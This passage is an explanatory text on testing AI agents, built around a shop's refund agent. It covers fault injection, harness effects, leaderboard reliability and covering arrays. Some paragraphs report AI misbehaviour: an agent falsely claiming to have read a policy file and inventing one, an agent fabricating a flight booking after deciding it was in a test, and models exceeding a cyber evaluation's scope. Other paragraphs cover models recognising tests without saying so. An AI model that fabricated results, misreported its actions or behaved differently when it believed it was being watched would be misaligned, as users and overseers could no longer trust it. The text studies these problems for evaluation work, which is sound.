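| Timeout after payment | No reply, although the refund went through | Check the status and not pay again |
| Malformed reply | A reply that breaks off before the outcome | Check the status before telling the customer anything |
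| Stale record | A day-old customer record from before the shop refunded her | Notice the record's date and check for an earlier refund |

A timeout before payment and a timeout after payment both belong to the level "no reply", and the agent can't tell them apart. If it always retries, it pays some customers twice, and if it never retries, some get nothing. A tester who simulates only the timeout before payment would conclude that retrying is safe.

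Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured how much the harness matters here. He ran tool calls that language models had already produced against a simulated service, lost or delayed the reply after the action had taken effect, and counted the actions in the service's own records. The action happened more than once in 66 of 100 trials with a simple harness and in none with a fuller one. The fuller harness gave each action a fixed identifier, so the service could recognise a repeated request, and checked with the service after an interruption. When Xu removed only the check, there were still no duplicates, but the harness could no longer determine whether the action had happened, so the shop might not know what to tell the customer.

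Agents have more trouble with faults that produce no error message. Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations on 120 scenarios covering 12 types of fault. They recorded the real tool responses, changed one, and checked how the agent reacted. The best configuration passed 105 scenarios and the worst 77. All five did worst on bad data, such as stale, contradictory or empty results. When a tool answered a question about India's current population with the 2011 census figure, three configurations presented it as current and two noticed the year. The weakest agent passed only 3 of 10 timeout scenarios, but all 10 once the harness retried failed calls. None of the fixes the researchers tried helped much with stale data. A stale record in a test should include its date, as the real one would, because otherwise even a perfect agent could not notice the problem.

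An agent may also make up information that a broken tool failed to supply. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how, in an earlier round of the joint exercise, an agent got an error when it tried to open the data-sharing policy. It falsely said that it had read the file, then made up a policy and followed it. The shop's testers should make the policy search fail in the same way.

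Testers must also decide how long a fault lasts and how often it occurs. Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used mostly permanent faults, and the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its normal score than one with 20 billion. But retrying cannot overcome a permanent fault, so testers probably can't infer much from these scores about how an agent would handle a payment service that fails for two seconds.

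In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), each tool call fails with a set probability λ, and a fixed random seed repeats the same faults for every system under comparison. An agent that makes n calls meets at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. At λ = 0.1, this is 27 per cent for the three calls in the headphones refund and 65 per cent for a task with ten calls. A longer task can therefore look harder simply because more calls can fail.

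### How driving simulations search for failures

Engineers who test automated cars often use a program to search for dangerous conditions instead of choosing them all by hand. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) simulated a car on a one-way street with parked vehicles and a pedestrian who steps out between them. They varied 16 conditions, including the vehicles' colours, the pedestrian's clothes and walking speed, and whether there was fog. Dividing the continuous conditions into levels still left 31.25 billion combinations.

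The researchers gave each simulation a score r, which was positive if the car obeyed the safety rule and negative if it hit something. A fast collision scored far below zero, while a near miss or a very gentle bump scored close to zero. Collisions were easy to find because the car's control program was simple, so they looked for conditions that made |r| as small as possible. These borderline cases are more useful to a designer than a crash no car could have avoided.

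The researchers compared three methods, giving each 20 trials of 200 simulations. One chose all the conditions at random. The other two began with 47 simulations that covered all 2,562 pairs of levels, then took the most promising results and used the remaining 153 simulations to vary the car's position, the pedestrian's speed and the position of one parked vehicle. One of these two varied them at random, and the other used *simulated annealing*, which tends to keep changes that improve the score but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. On average, simulated annealing came closest to the boundary and the fully random method did worst. The study used only one street and one basic controller, so it is stronger evidence for the approach than for the size of its advantage.

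A refund is either right or wrong, so a single run doesn't show whether a search program is getting closer to a failure. The testers could run each combination ten times and use the share of failures as a score, ranking three failures in ten above none. But each step of the search would then take ten runs, and chance would make the score unreliable.

The behaviour of simulated people also affects what a test reveals. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) found that pedestrians who responded to the car produced about twice as many useful tests as pedestrians who moved pseudo-randomly. A test counted as useful if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Similarly, a simulated customer who argues with a refusal may reveal more than a fixed list of messages, provided the customer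 doesn't invent details such as an order number.

### Comparing test logs with production logs

The test environment will still differ from the shop in ways nobody intended. To find these differences, the testers can record and compare the length of messages, the number and order of tool calls, the share of searches that find nothing, the wording of errors and the time between messages in both places. They might find, for example, that real customers often return after two hours and simulated customers never do. This would show that the test is missing a condition, idle time, which the factor table left out.

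Testers should compare real and simulated runs with similar conditions. The payment service fails to confirm in two-thirds of the table's combinations but should do so very rarely in real use, so overall averages would differ even if the simulated tools were perfect. For example, testers could compare real and simulated requests for whole orders delivered 15 to 30 days ago with a confirmed payment. If the agent makes three tool calls in the real runs and six in the simulated ones, something in the environment probably explains the difference.

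*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, makes a similar distinction about agents that suspect a test. If the task itself causes the suspicion and also occurs in real use, it should raise the same suspicion there, so the test still represents real use reasonably well. Suspicion that comes from the environment is a bigger problem because it occurs only in tests. For example, a customer's implausible story makes the task suspicious, while a customer address like bob@example.com makes the environment suspicious.

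### Models that recognise a test

The Singaporean and Korean institutes had seen agents react to such clues in earlier tests, where the data included phone numbers that looked invented and web addresses that pointed to the tester's own machine. They replaced these for the joint exercise, and open suspicion became rare. Baek and colleagues found it in only one task, flight booking. When the booking site would not open, one agent concluded that it was in a "demo/test environment", made up a reservation and added the flights to the calendar. A real customer would have gone to the airport without a ticket, but we can't tell from this run whether the agent would have made up a reservation for a real customer.

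Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, although, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes, the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found in each a signal that separated test prompts from real ones. When one prompt of each kind was compared, the signal correctly indicated which was the test more than 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

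A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports UK AISI's results for two Claude models, both since superseded. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5 per cent. But the rate at which they mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. A tester who searched only for phrases such as "this is a test" would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

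Such searches can still expose a badly made test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in real traffic. The rates were similar except in one evaluation, which used attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. A high rate suggests that a test looks contrived, but according to the report, a low rate is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

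A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. It may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it thinks nothing it does in a simulation has consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). Researchers have shown that models can often recognise tests, but there is less evidence on how much this changes their behaviour, and some of it comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to act differently in tests. For the refund agent, the most useful check is probably to rerun the same requests with one clue removed at a time and see whether its decisions change.

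### Why realism and isolation conflict

An isolated environment tends to contain clues that it is a test. Websites do not load, emails get no replies and nobody else seems to be using the system. Testers can remove these clues by connecting the agent to real services, but its mistakes can then affect real people. Testers in the joint exercise faced this choice with Slack, where the agents' messages appeared in a real workspace.

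The danger grows with the agent's abilities. In July 2026, UK AISI recorded 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of a cyber evaluation. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately allowed internet access to make the test realistic. It now plans to restrict network access more precisely and to monitor evaluations while they run. Testers can also give models internet access by accident. OpenAI (2026) describes a separate evaluation by an outside company in which a misconfiguration gave models internet access they were not supposed to have.

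The shop can avoid much of the conflict by putting its barriers where the agent is unlikely to notice them. The simulated payment service can use the real one's address, and the mail server can accept and store messages without sending them. Before the first run, a tester should try to reach an outside website from the test machines and confirm that the attempt fails. The environment should also contain no working payment credentials, so that the agent cannot spend the shop's money even if the network barrier fails.

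## Measuring how much each condition changes the result

The testers can now set every condition in the factor table but can't give all eight factors equal attention, so they need to know which ones change the results most. The simplest method is a one-factor experiment, in which the tester changes one condition, holds everything else fixed and repeats the runs. For example, a tester could send the headphones request 50 times with the current policy document in the archive and 50 times with the outdated one, resetting the agent's memory before each run.

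Ten runs at each level may be too few. If the current harness handles 9 of 10 requests correctly and the new one handles 7 of 10, chance alone could easily produce the gap. Repeated runs at a single level show how much results vary when nothing has changed, and a factor should count as important only if changing it changes the results by clearly more than that.

### Memory limits

The shop's table leaves out computing resources, which can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6 per cent of tasks were failing because of machine errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

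The trouble came from how Anthropic enforced the limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The software that runs the tasks has separate settings for the amount it reserves for a task and the amount at which it shuts the task down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so a momentary spike in memory could end a run. The leaderboard's provider let tasks exceed their allocation for a while.

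Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Between those two extremes, machine errors fell from 5.8 to 0.5 per cent and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. A difference in success rate that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

Preventing crashes does not explain most of the improvement in scores. Between the recommended resources and three times that amount, errors fell to 2.1 per cent, but scores changed no more than they would by chance, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, because the additional memory let agents solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before.

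In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the installation uses up the memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours agents that need little memory, while a generous one favours agents that make good use of whatever they have. Both abilities are worth testing, but scores from the two settings measure different things.

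The size of the effect depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in real software projects, Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each. Quintupling the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. The company advises readers to doubt any leaderboard lead of less than 3 points until they know the setups match.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to choose resources for version 4.0 that no longer affect the scores, and have given every task the same eight-hour time limit. Any later change to the resources will count as a new version, and testers will have to run the agents again. The shop could set its own time limit for refund requests in the same way, by starting with far more time than the agent needs and reducing it until the results begin to change.

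### Swapping the harness

The harness is one row in the factor table, but replacing it changes many things at once. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, holds the tasks, model version, deadline and input window size fixed, but the prompts, tool formats and rules for retrying and stopping all change with the harness. A test like this can show that the harness affects the result, but not which part of it is responsible.

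In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (July 2026), Vats and Golev compared three open-source harnesses, running each with two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. Each of the six harness-model pairs attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once.

| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
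| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. With 50 tasks, an 8-point gap is only four tasks, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 18 points. The pass rates are also slightly uncertain because the study's breakdown of failures lists 17 solved tasks for Goose with MiniMax, while a pass rate of 38 per cent implies 19.

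The difference in tokens is too large to be noise, although some of it may arise because the harnesses report tokens differently. OpenCode also had no turn limit, while the other two had to stop after 40 turns. This explains little of the difference, because OpenCode took only about 1.2 times as many turns as Goose.

Harnesses with similar pass rates can still fail in different ways. When Goose got stuck, it usually stopped without submitting an answer, whereas OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong one. A shop would much rather have an agent that gives up and calls a human than one that pays the wrong customer. The harnesses also solved different tasks. On the eight that required writing a program from scratch, OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 69 per cent of its runs and the others in 38 per cent, though each figure comes from only 16 runs.

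τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, is closer to the refund agent's work. It comes with four harnesses, and Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in each of them on the same 15 retail tasks. The table gives the number of tasks each pair solved.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
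| tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| react | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o tied for first place in the "act" harness and came last in "react", but the changes in ranking could easily be luck. When the researchers repeated the same test of Sonnet with tool-calling, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11, and the largest gap between harnesses for any model was four tasks. None of the three models showed a statistically significant difference between its best and worst harness. All three did worst in "react", however, which suggests that this harness has a real effect.

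### Why one-factor tests miss interactions

A one-factor experiment tests only its starting point and the combinations that differ from it in one factor. If the shop's testers start from the successful headphones refund, they will try 16 of the 3,456 combinations, the starting point plus one for each of the 15 other levels. They would find the wrongful refusal, but only because the headphones order happens to be 20 days old.

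Tests that change one factor at a time would also miss any failure that takes two changes to produce. Suppose the new harness retries a payment when no reply arrives, and the present harness does not. A double payment then requires both the new harness and a missing reply. If testing starts from the present harness and a service that confirms each payment, no one-factor test includes both.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found a large interaction between models and harnesses. They tested 66 configurations, mostly five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, two of the models solved these numbers of tasks in two of the harnesses:

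| Model | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 |

Claude in OpenHands solved 36 tasks. Changing only the model to GPT reduced that by 5, and changing only the harness to PI reduced it by 17. With both changes, GPT in PI solved 38 tasks, more than any other configuration on that benchmark, whereas adding the two separate effects would have predicted 36 − 5 − 17 = 14. A tester who tried each change separately would have seen both lower the score and had no reason to combine them.

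Each configuration had only one scored run per task, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference of 24 tasks between the predicted and actual numbers. Even if every task were a coin toss, that difference would typically vary by about eight tasks. A repeat would probably give a somewhat smaller difference, because this is the most extreme contrast in the study.

A plausible mechanism is that PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so a command that hangs can leave the agent waiting until the whole run ends. This happened in 34 runs across two benchmarks. GPT set its own time limit on most of its commands in PI, so the missing default should have hurt it less. The tasks also matter, since the best harness differed between benchmarks for four of the five models.

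Other comparisons also suggest that no harness is best for every model. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tried seven harnesses with ten models and found no overall winner, and in *When Agents Fail* (2026) the ranking of four harnesses changed with both the model and the benchmark. The harness hardly affects some models' results. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), GLM-5.1's results varied by at most 0.9 points between harnesses, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved between 69.8 and 92.3 per cent of tasks at the first attempt, depending on the harness. Testing only GLM-5.1 would therefore have made the choice of harness seem unimportant.

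To find interactions, testers have to change several factors together. With two or three factors they can try every combination, but with eight they need a well-chosen subset, such as a covering array.

### Splitting the variation into parts

A table of results for fifty models and a dozen harnesses is hard to read. *Variance decomposition* summarises such results by estimating how much of the spread comes from the models, from the harnesses, from the tasks and from particular combinations of them.

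*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) applies generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. Exam candidates might rank in a different order if someone else marked their papers, and models might similarly rank in a different order if they were tested with another harness.

The researchers used 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent test results. The runs cover nine benchmarks with 1,117 tasks, 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Each run either passed or failed. Most combinations are missing because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses, and 11 of the 13 harnesses were used on only one benchmark each.

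For each benchmark, Hardy and colleagues express the log-odds of success as a sum of effects, with one each for the task, the model and the harness, and one for each pair of these. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance of success, and higher values mean a better one. They then estimate the variance of each kind of effect, which measures how widely it is spread. A large model–harness variance means that many models do much better or worse in particular harnesses than one would expect from the model and harness effects alone, as GPT did in PI.

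From these variances, the researchers calculate how far a ranking of models would hold up with other harnesses and tasks of the same kind:

reliability = V_M ÷ (V_M + V_MH/h + V_MT/t + V_E/(h × t))

V_M is the variance between models, V_MH the model–harness variance, V_MT the model–task variance, and V_E the residual, which includes chance. The testers run every model in h harnesses on the same t tasks. Reliability ranges from 0, if the scores reflect no lasting differences between models, to 1, if they reflect only those differences. The formula leaves out the harness's own effect and the task's difficulty, because a harness or task that shifts every model's score equally doesn't change their order.

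As the number of tasks grows, the two terms divided by t shrink towards zero, but V_MH/h does not. The reliability therefore rises towards a limit of V_M ÷ (V_M + V_MH/h). Adding tasks doesn't show testers how the models would do in a harness they haven't tried.

Suppose that V_M is 1, V_MH is 0.5, V_MT is 2 and V_E is 3.29, the value that this kind of analysis assigns to the residual in pass-or-fail results (π²/3). With two harnesses and 50 tasks, the reliability is

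1 ÷ (1 + 0.5/2 + 2/50 + 3.29/100) = 1 ÷ 1.3229 ≈ 0.76.

The testers could use the same 100 runs per model in other ways:

| Harnesses | Tasks in each harness | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.78 |
| 2 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.80 |

Four harnesses with 25 tasks each give a more reliable ranking than two harnesses with an unlimited number of tasks. But ten harnesses leave room for only ten tasks each, so the ranking depends too much on which tasks are chosen. Adding a harness also takes more work than adding a task, and the formula doesn't account for this.

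### How reliable the leaderboards are

On the nine real benchmarks, the reliability of the model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. It was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites. That benchmark already has 300 tasks, and an unlimited number would raise its reliability only to 0.153. The airline part of τ-bench would gain the most from unlimited tasks, rising from 0.572 to 0.669.

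Hardy and colleagues found that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of taking them from one, raises the expected reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Reaching a reliability of about 0.71 would take only 14 tasks from each benchmark and cost about $8,100, compared with over $47,000 for running everything.

The harness also affected which tasks an agent solved, even when it barely changed the total number solved. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84 per cent probability that success on particular tasks varied more with the harness than with the model. This fits Vats and Golev's results, in which OpenHands-SDK matched OpenCode overall but did much better at writing new programs.

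These estimates are rough because they rest on few harnesses. Across all nine benchmarks, the typical harness effect was estimated to be almost the same size as the typical model effect (standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.78), but the 95 per cent interval for the harness standard deviation runs from 0.06 to 1.74. A good benchmark can have low reliability if the models being compared are about equally good, because V_M is then small and the models are hard to rank with any test. Few combinations of model, harness and task were run more than once, so the analysis can't separate chance from interactions between the three. *MedicalHarness* estimates the variation between repeated runs separately, which requires testers to run the same combination more than once.

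### What a benchmark score measures

If the harness matters this much, a leaderboard score listed under a model's name partly reflects the harness. Researchers disagree about how to handle this.

Vats and Golev argue for reporting results for the model and harness together. A developer never uses a model without a harness for this kind of work, and the pair determines what she pays, how long she waits and how closely she has to supervise. Li and colleagues want testers to evaluate the model, harness and task together. Their results weaken the case for the compromise of testing each model in its maker's own harness. Claude did best in Anthropic's Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT didn't get its highest score in OpenAI's Codex on any of them.

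Other researchers want to isolate the model, because people also use these scores to choose a model for their own harness or to judge whether models are improving. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept that people deploy a model and harness together, but argue that comparing models requires separating out the model's contribution. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench tasks, running each combination twice. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. When they compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, the models' order reversed in six of the nine cases.

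A large ratio was likely because the researchers picked three models with similar scores and built harnesses that ranged from a minimal one to one with checks, error recovery and the ability to undo steps. They don't present 7.8 as a universal figure. Three of the six reversals also depend on a lead of half a point, which is one run in 200. The experiment still shows that when models have similar scores, the harness can easily matter more than the choice of model.

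Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found a more extreme case in ComtradeBench, a benchmark some of them had helped to build. An agent has to download trade records page by page, remove duplicates, handle errors and submit the result. The original harness did nearly all of this itself. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8. The scoring was also faulty, because it checked the format of the submission and gave invented records the same mark as correct ones.

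The researchers then left those decisions to the model and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Average scores for eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Changing only the scoring had not separated the models, because the seven models tested in the original harness had submitted identical files. They conclude that a score is evidence of a model's ability only if the model makes the decisions that the benchmark is supposed to test and the scoring checks whether the work is correct. Otherwise, the score measures the performance of the whole system at best.

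This seems right, but it leaves open which harness to use for a fair comparison. Even a very simple harness can suit one model better than another. PI is deliberately simple, and on Terminal-Bench 4 it gave GPT its best result and Claude its worst. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that any standard harness will suit some models better than others. They would accept either a single harness for all models or a grid of several, as long as the testers disclose what they used. With a grid, testers can average over harnesses, but the result still depends on which ones they include.

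The results of Hardy and colleagues support both sides, which make different claims. On the same runs from nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.148 and 0.841 when they ranked models alone, and between 0.935 and 0.994 when they ranked pairs of models and harnesses. The fit between a model and a harness is noise to someone who wants to know which model is better in general, but it is part of what a buyer of the pair pays for.

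In the worked example, suppose the shop tests several models in its present harness on 100 tasks each. The ranking has a reliability of 0.64 as a guide to which model is better across harnesses. If the shop only wants to know which model works best in its own harness, the model–harness variance counts as a real difference between models, and the reliability rises to 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 5.29/100), or about 0.97. The shop then needs to test other harnesses only if it plans to switch to one, as it does with the new version in its factor table.

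A benchmark can rank agents reliably and still give unreliable scores. If the test requests happen to be easy, every agent's score rises and the order stays the same. Hardy and colleagues calculated the reliability of the scores separately, counting such shifts as errors, and found that it was close to zero for several benchmarks. The shop may therefore be right that one agent is better than another but wrong to expect the better one to get 95 per cent of real refund decisions right.

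## Covering combinations of conditions with few tests

The shop's testers can't run all 3,456 combinations whenever something changes, but varying one factor at a time misses failures that take two changes to produce. *Combinatorial testing* is a compromise that works because a single test covers many small combinations at once. A test with an outdated policy, a wrong note and a request in Spanish covers three pairs of levels, and a test that sets all eight factors covers 28.

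### All the pairs in five tests

Suppose a system has four factors with two levels each, written 0 and 1, which makes 16 combinations. A tester runs only these five:

0000, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110

The first two factors take the values 00, 01, 10, 11 and 11, so all four possible pairs occur. The same holds for any other two factors. A *covering array* of strength t is a list of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once, so these five tests form a covering array of strength two. Each test covers six of the 24 pairs, so four tests could cover them all only without repeating a pair, and no set of four tests does this.

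Testers can also measure a list that falls short. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define *t-way coverage* as

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| ÷ |Uᵗ|

Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in the tests, and Uᵗ is the set of all that can occur. The first three of the five tests contain 17 of the 24 pairs, so their two-way coverage is 71 per cent.

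The savings grow with the number of factors. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008) show an array of 13 tests that covers every triple for ten two-level factors, which have 1,024 possible combinations. For n factors with v levels each, the number of tests needed to cover all t-way combinations grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, so it rises much faster with t than with n. With 20 five-level factors, their tool needed 444 tests to cover all triples and 3,019 to cover all four-way combinations. With 30 factors, the four-way total rose only to 3,749.

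### Sixteen tests for the refund agent

The refund agent's factor table contains 229 pairs of levels. Covering them takes at least 16 tests, because request type and record state alone form 16 pairs and each test can include only one of those. There are 1,289 triples, which need at least 48 tests (4 × 4 × 3).

For the pairs, 16 tests are also enough:

| Test | Request | Record | Payment | Policy | Note | Language | Harness | Checking agent |
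|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole order | up to 14 days | confirmed | current | none | English | new | yes |
| 2 | whole order | 15–30 days | confirmed | outdated | none | English | present | no |
| 3 | whole order | over 30 days | no reply | both | correct | Spanish | present | yes |
| 4 | whole order | refunded | error | current | wrong | Spanish | new | no |
| 5 | one item | up to 14 days | confirmed | both | wrong | Spanish | present | no |
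| 6 | one item | 15–30 days | error | current | correct | English | new | no |
| 7 | one item | over 30 days | error | current | none | English | present | yes |
| 8 | one item | refunded | no reply | outdated | correct | Spanish | new | yes |
| 9 | no order named | up to 14 days | no reply | current | none | Spanish | present | no |
| 10 | no order named | 15–30 days | error | both | wrong | Spanish | new | yes |
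| 11 | no order named | over 30 days | confirmed | outdated | wrong | English | new | no |
| 12 | no order named | refunded | confirmed | both | correct | English | present | yes |
| 13 | question only | up to 14 days | error | outdated | correct | English | new | yes |
| 14 | question only | 15–30 days | no reply | current | wrong | Spanish | present | yes |
| 15 | question only | over 30 days | confirmed | current | correct | Spanish | new | no |
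| 16 | question only | refunded | no reply | both | none | English | present | no |

Test 2 has the same conditions as the wrongful headphones refusal. The one-factor experiment described earlier also used 16 combinations, but it covered only 133 of the 229 pairs (58 per cent) because it left out every pair in which both levels differ from the starting point.

Covering a pair of conditions does not guarantee finding the failure a tester expects from it. Suppose again that the new harness retries a payment when no reply arrives, so some customers get their money twice. The new harness and a missing reply occur together only in test 8. In that test the shop has already refunded the item, so a correct agent makes no payment and the harness has nothing to retry. The double payment also requires a refund request and a recent enough order, so it depends on four factors. Only an array of strength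 four is certain to include such a case, and it would need at least 144 tests.

A tester who suspects this failure can create the conditions for it with less work by changing the payment response in test 6 from "error" to "no reply". This loses no pair, because other tests contain all the pairs that "error" formed there. Covering arrays often have some slack of this kind, which is best used to include the cases that worry the testers most.

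### Building an array

Finding the smallest array is hard in general, so most tools build one greedily, making the best choice available at each step. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues, 2020) describes two greedy approaches, one of which adds one test at a time, choosing each to cover as many new pairs as it can. For the refund agent, the first test would cover 28 new pairs, and later tests would cover fewer and fewer.

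The other approach adds one factor at a time. It would start with the 16 combinations of request type and record state, then give each of these tests the payment response that covers the most new pairs, then do the same with the policy document, and so on. Whenever this leaves some pairs uncovered, it adds tests for them. Testers rarely need to write such a program themselves. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several existing ones, including ACTS, AETG, PICT and CASA. To cover all pairs of seven three-level factors, the tools that Ahmed and colleagues compared needed between 14 and 17 tests.

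Deleting tests that contain impossible combinations can leave possible ones untested. Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021) describe a shopping app that does not offer same-day delivery abroad and accepts gift cards only for same-day delivery within the country. A covering array that ignores these rules includes a $50 international order with same-day delivery and a gift card. The tester can't run that test, but deleting it also removes the array's only test of a $50 order with a gift card, which is a possible pair.

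The refund agent's testers would have the same trouble if the present harness could not connect to a checking agent. Tests 3, 7, 12 and 14 would then be impossible to run, and deleting test 3 would remove the only request to refund a whole order over 30 days old. The testers therefore have to give the tool the constraints before it generates any tests, so that it builds no forbidden tests and still covers every permitted pair.

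### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

A pairwise array is a good choice only if few failures require more than two conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted the conditions required for each failure in 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing scientific data. Of these failures, 67 per cent required only one condition, 93 per cent required two or fewer, and 98 per cent required three or fewer.

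They compared this with earlier studies of other software. In 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of conditions would have revealed 97 per cent of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions caused more than 70 per cent of failures, and no failure needed more than six. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, calls this pattern the *interaction rule*. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they cannot guarantee finding every defect.

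These studies could count only failures that somebody had noticed and described well enough. A failure that needs seven conditions to coincide is rare, so it is less likely to get into a database of error reports. The figures therefore probably overstate somewhat how well the rule holds.

Pairwise tests also did much worse on some of the programs. One was the Remote Agent, which planned a NASA spacecraft's operations without human help. According to Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, pairwise tests found over 80 per cent of certain flaws in its planning, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. In a module that helps aircraft avoid collisions, pairwise tests detected 53 per cent of the faults researchers planted, and it took five-way combinations to detect them all.

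Ahmed and colleagues found much less benefit from higher strengths. They planted 1,368 faults, each a single small change, in 37 train-control programs and ran tests from covering arrays of three different strengths.

| Combinations covered | Average number of tests | Average share of faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 19.6 | 52.3% |
| Triples | 50.5 | 57.2% |
| Four-way | 105.8 | 60.9% |

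Moving from pairs to four-way combinations required five times as many tests and detected under nine percentage points more of the planted changes, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of those changes may have had no effect that any test could detect. Timing may also explain the small gain, because these programs contain timers and their behaviour can depend on when inputs arrive as well as on what they are. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo had warned that the method might work less well for software that depends on sequences of events.

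That warning applies to agents, whose behaviour is a sequence of steps. Testers can partly address it with *sequence covering arrays*, which are sets of tests in which every small group of events occurs in every possible order. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* uses them to rearrange the answer options in multiple-choice questions, because their order can affect a language model's choice. The refund agent's testers could similarly vary whether a customer gives her order number before or after she complains, but they could not control the order of the agent's own steps.

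### What is known for AI systems

No study appears to have counted how many conditions it takes to make AI agents fail, so it is unknown whether the interaction rule holds for them. Two studies from 2026 come fairly close to doing this, but neither tests an agent that acts over many steps.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that answer questions about pictures. They distorted the picture in five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each distortion had four strengths, which gave 40 single distortions and 400 joint ones. They then took the questions each model answered correctly both without distortion and under all 40 single distortions. Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, failed 29 and 26 per cent of these under at least one joint distortion. In one case, a slight blur and a few altered characters each left the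 answer unchanged, but together they changed it from "black" to "brown".

A tester who looked only at average scores would hardly have noticed, since fewer than 0.6 per cent of the joint tests failed. For the two Qwen models, Wan and Wang compared how many of the vulnerable questions different choices of 25 joint tests would find:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
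| At random | 43–44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53–57% |
| Strongest distortions first | 65–68% |
| Distortions that had most often made other models fail | 80% |

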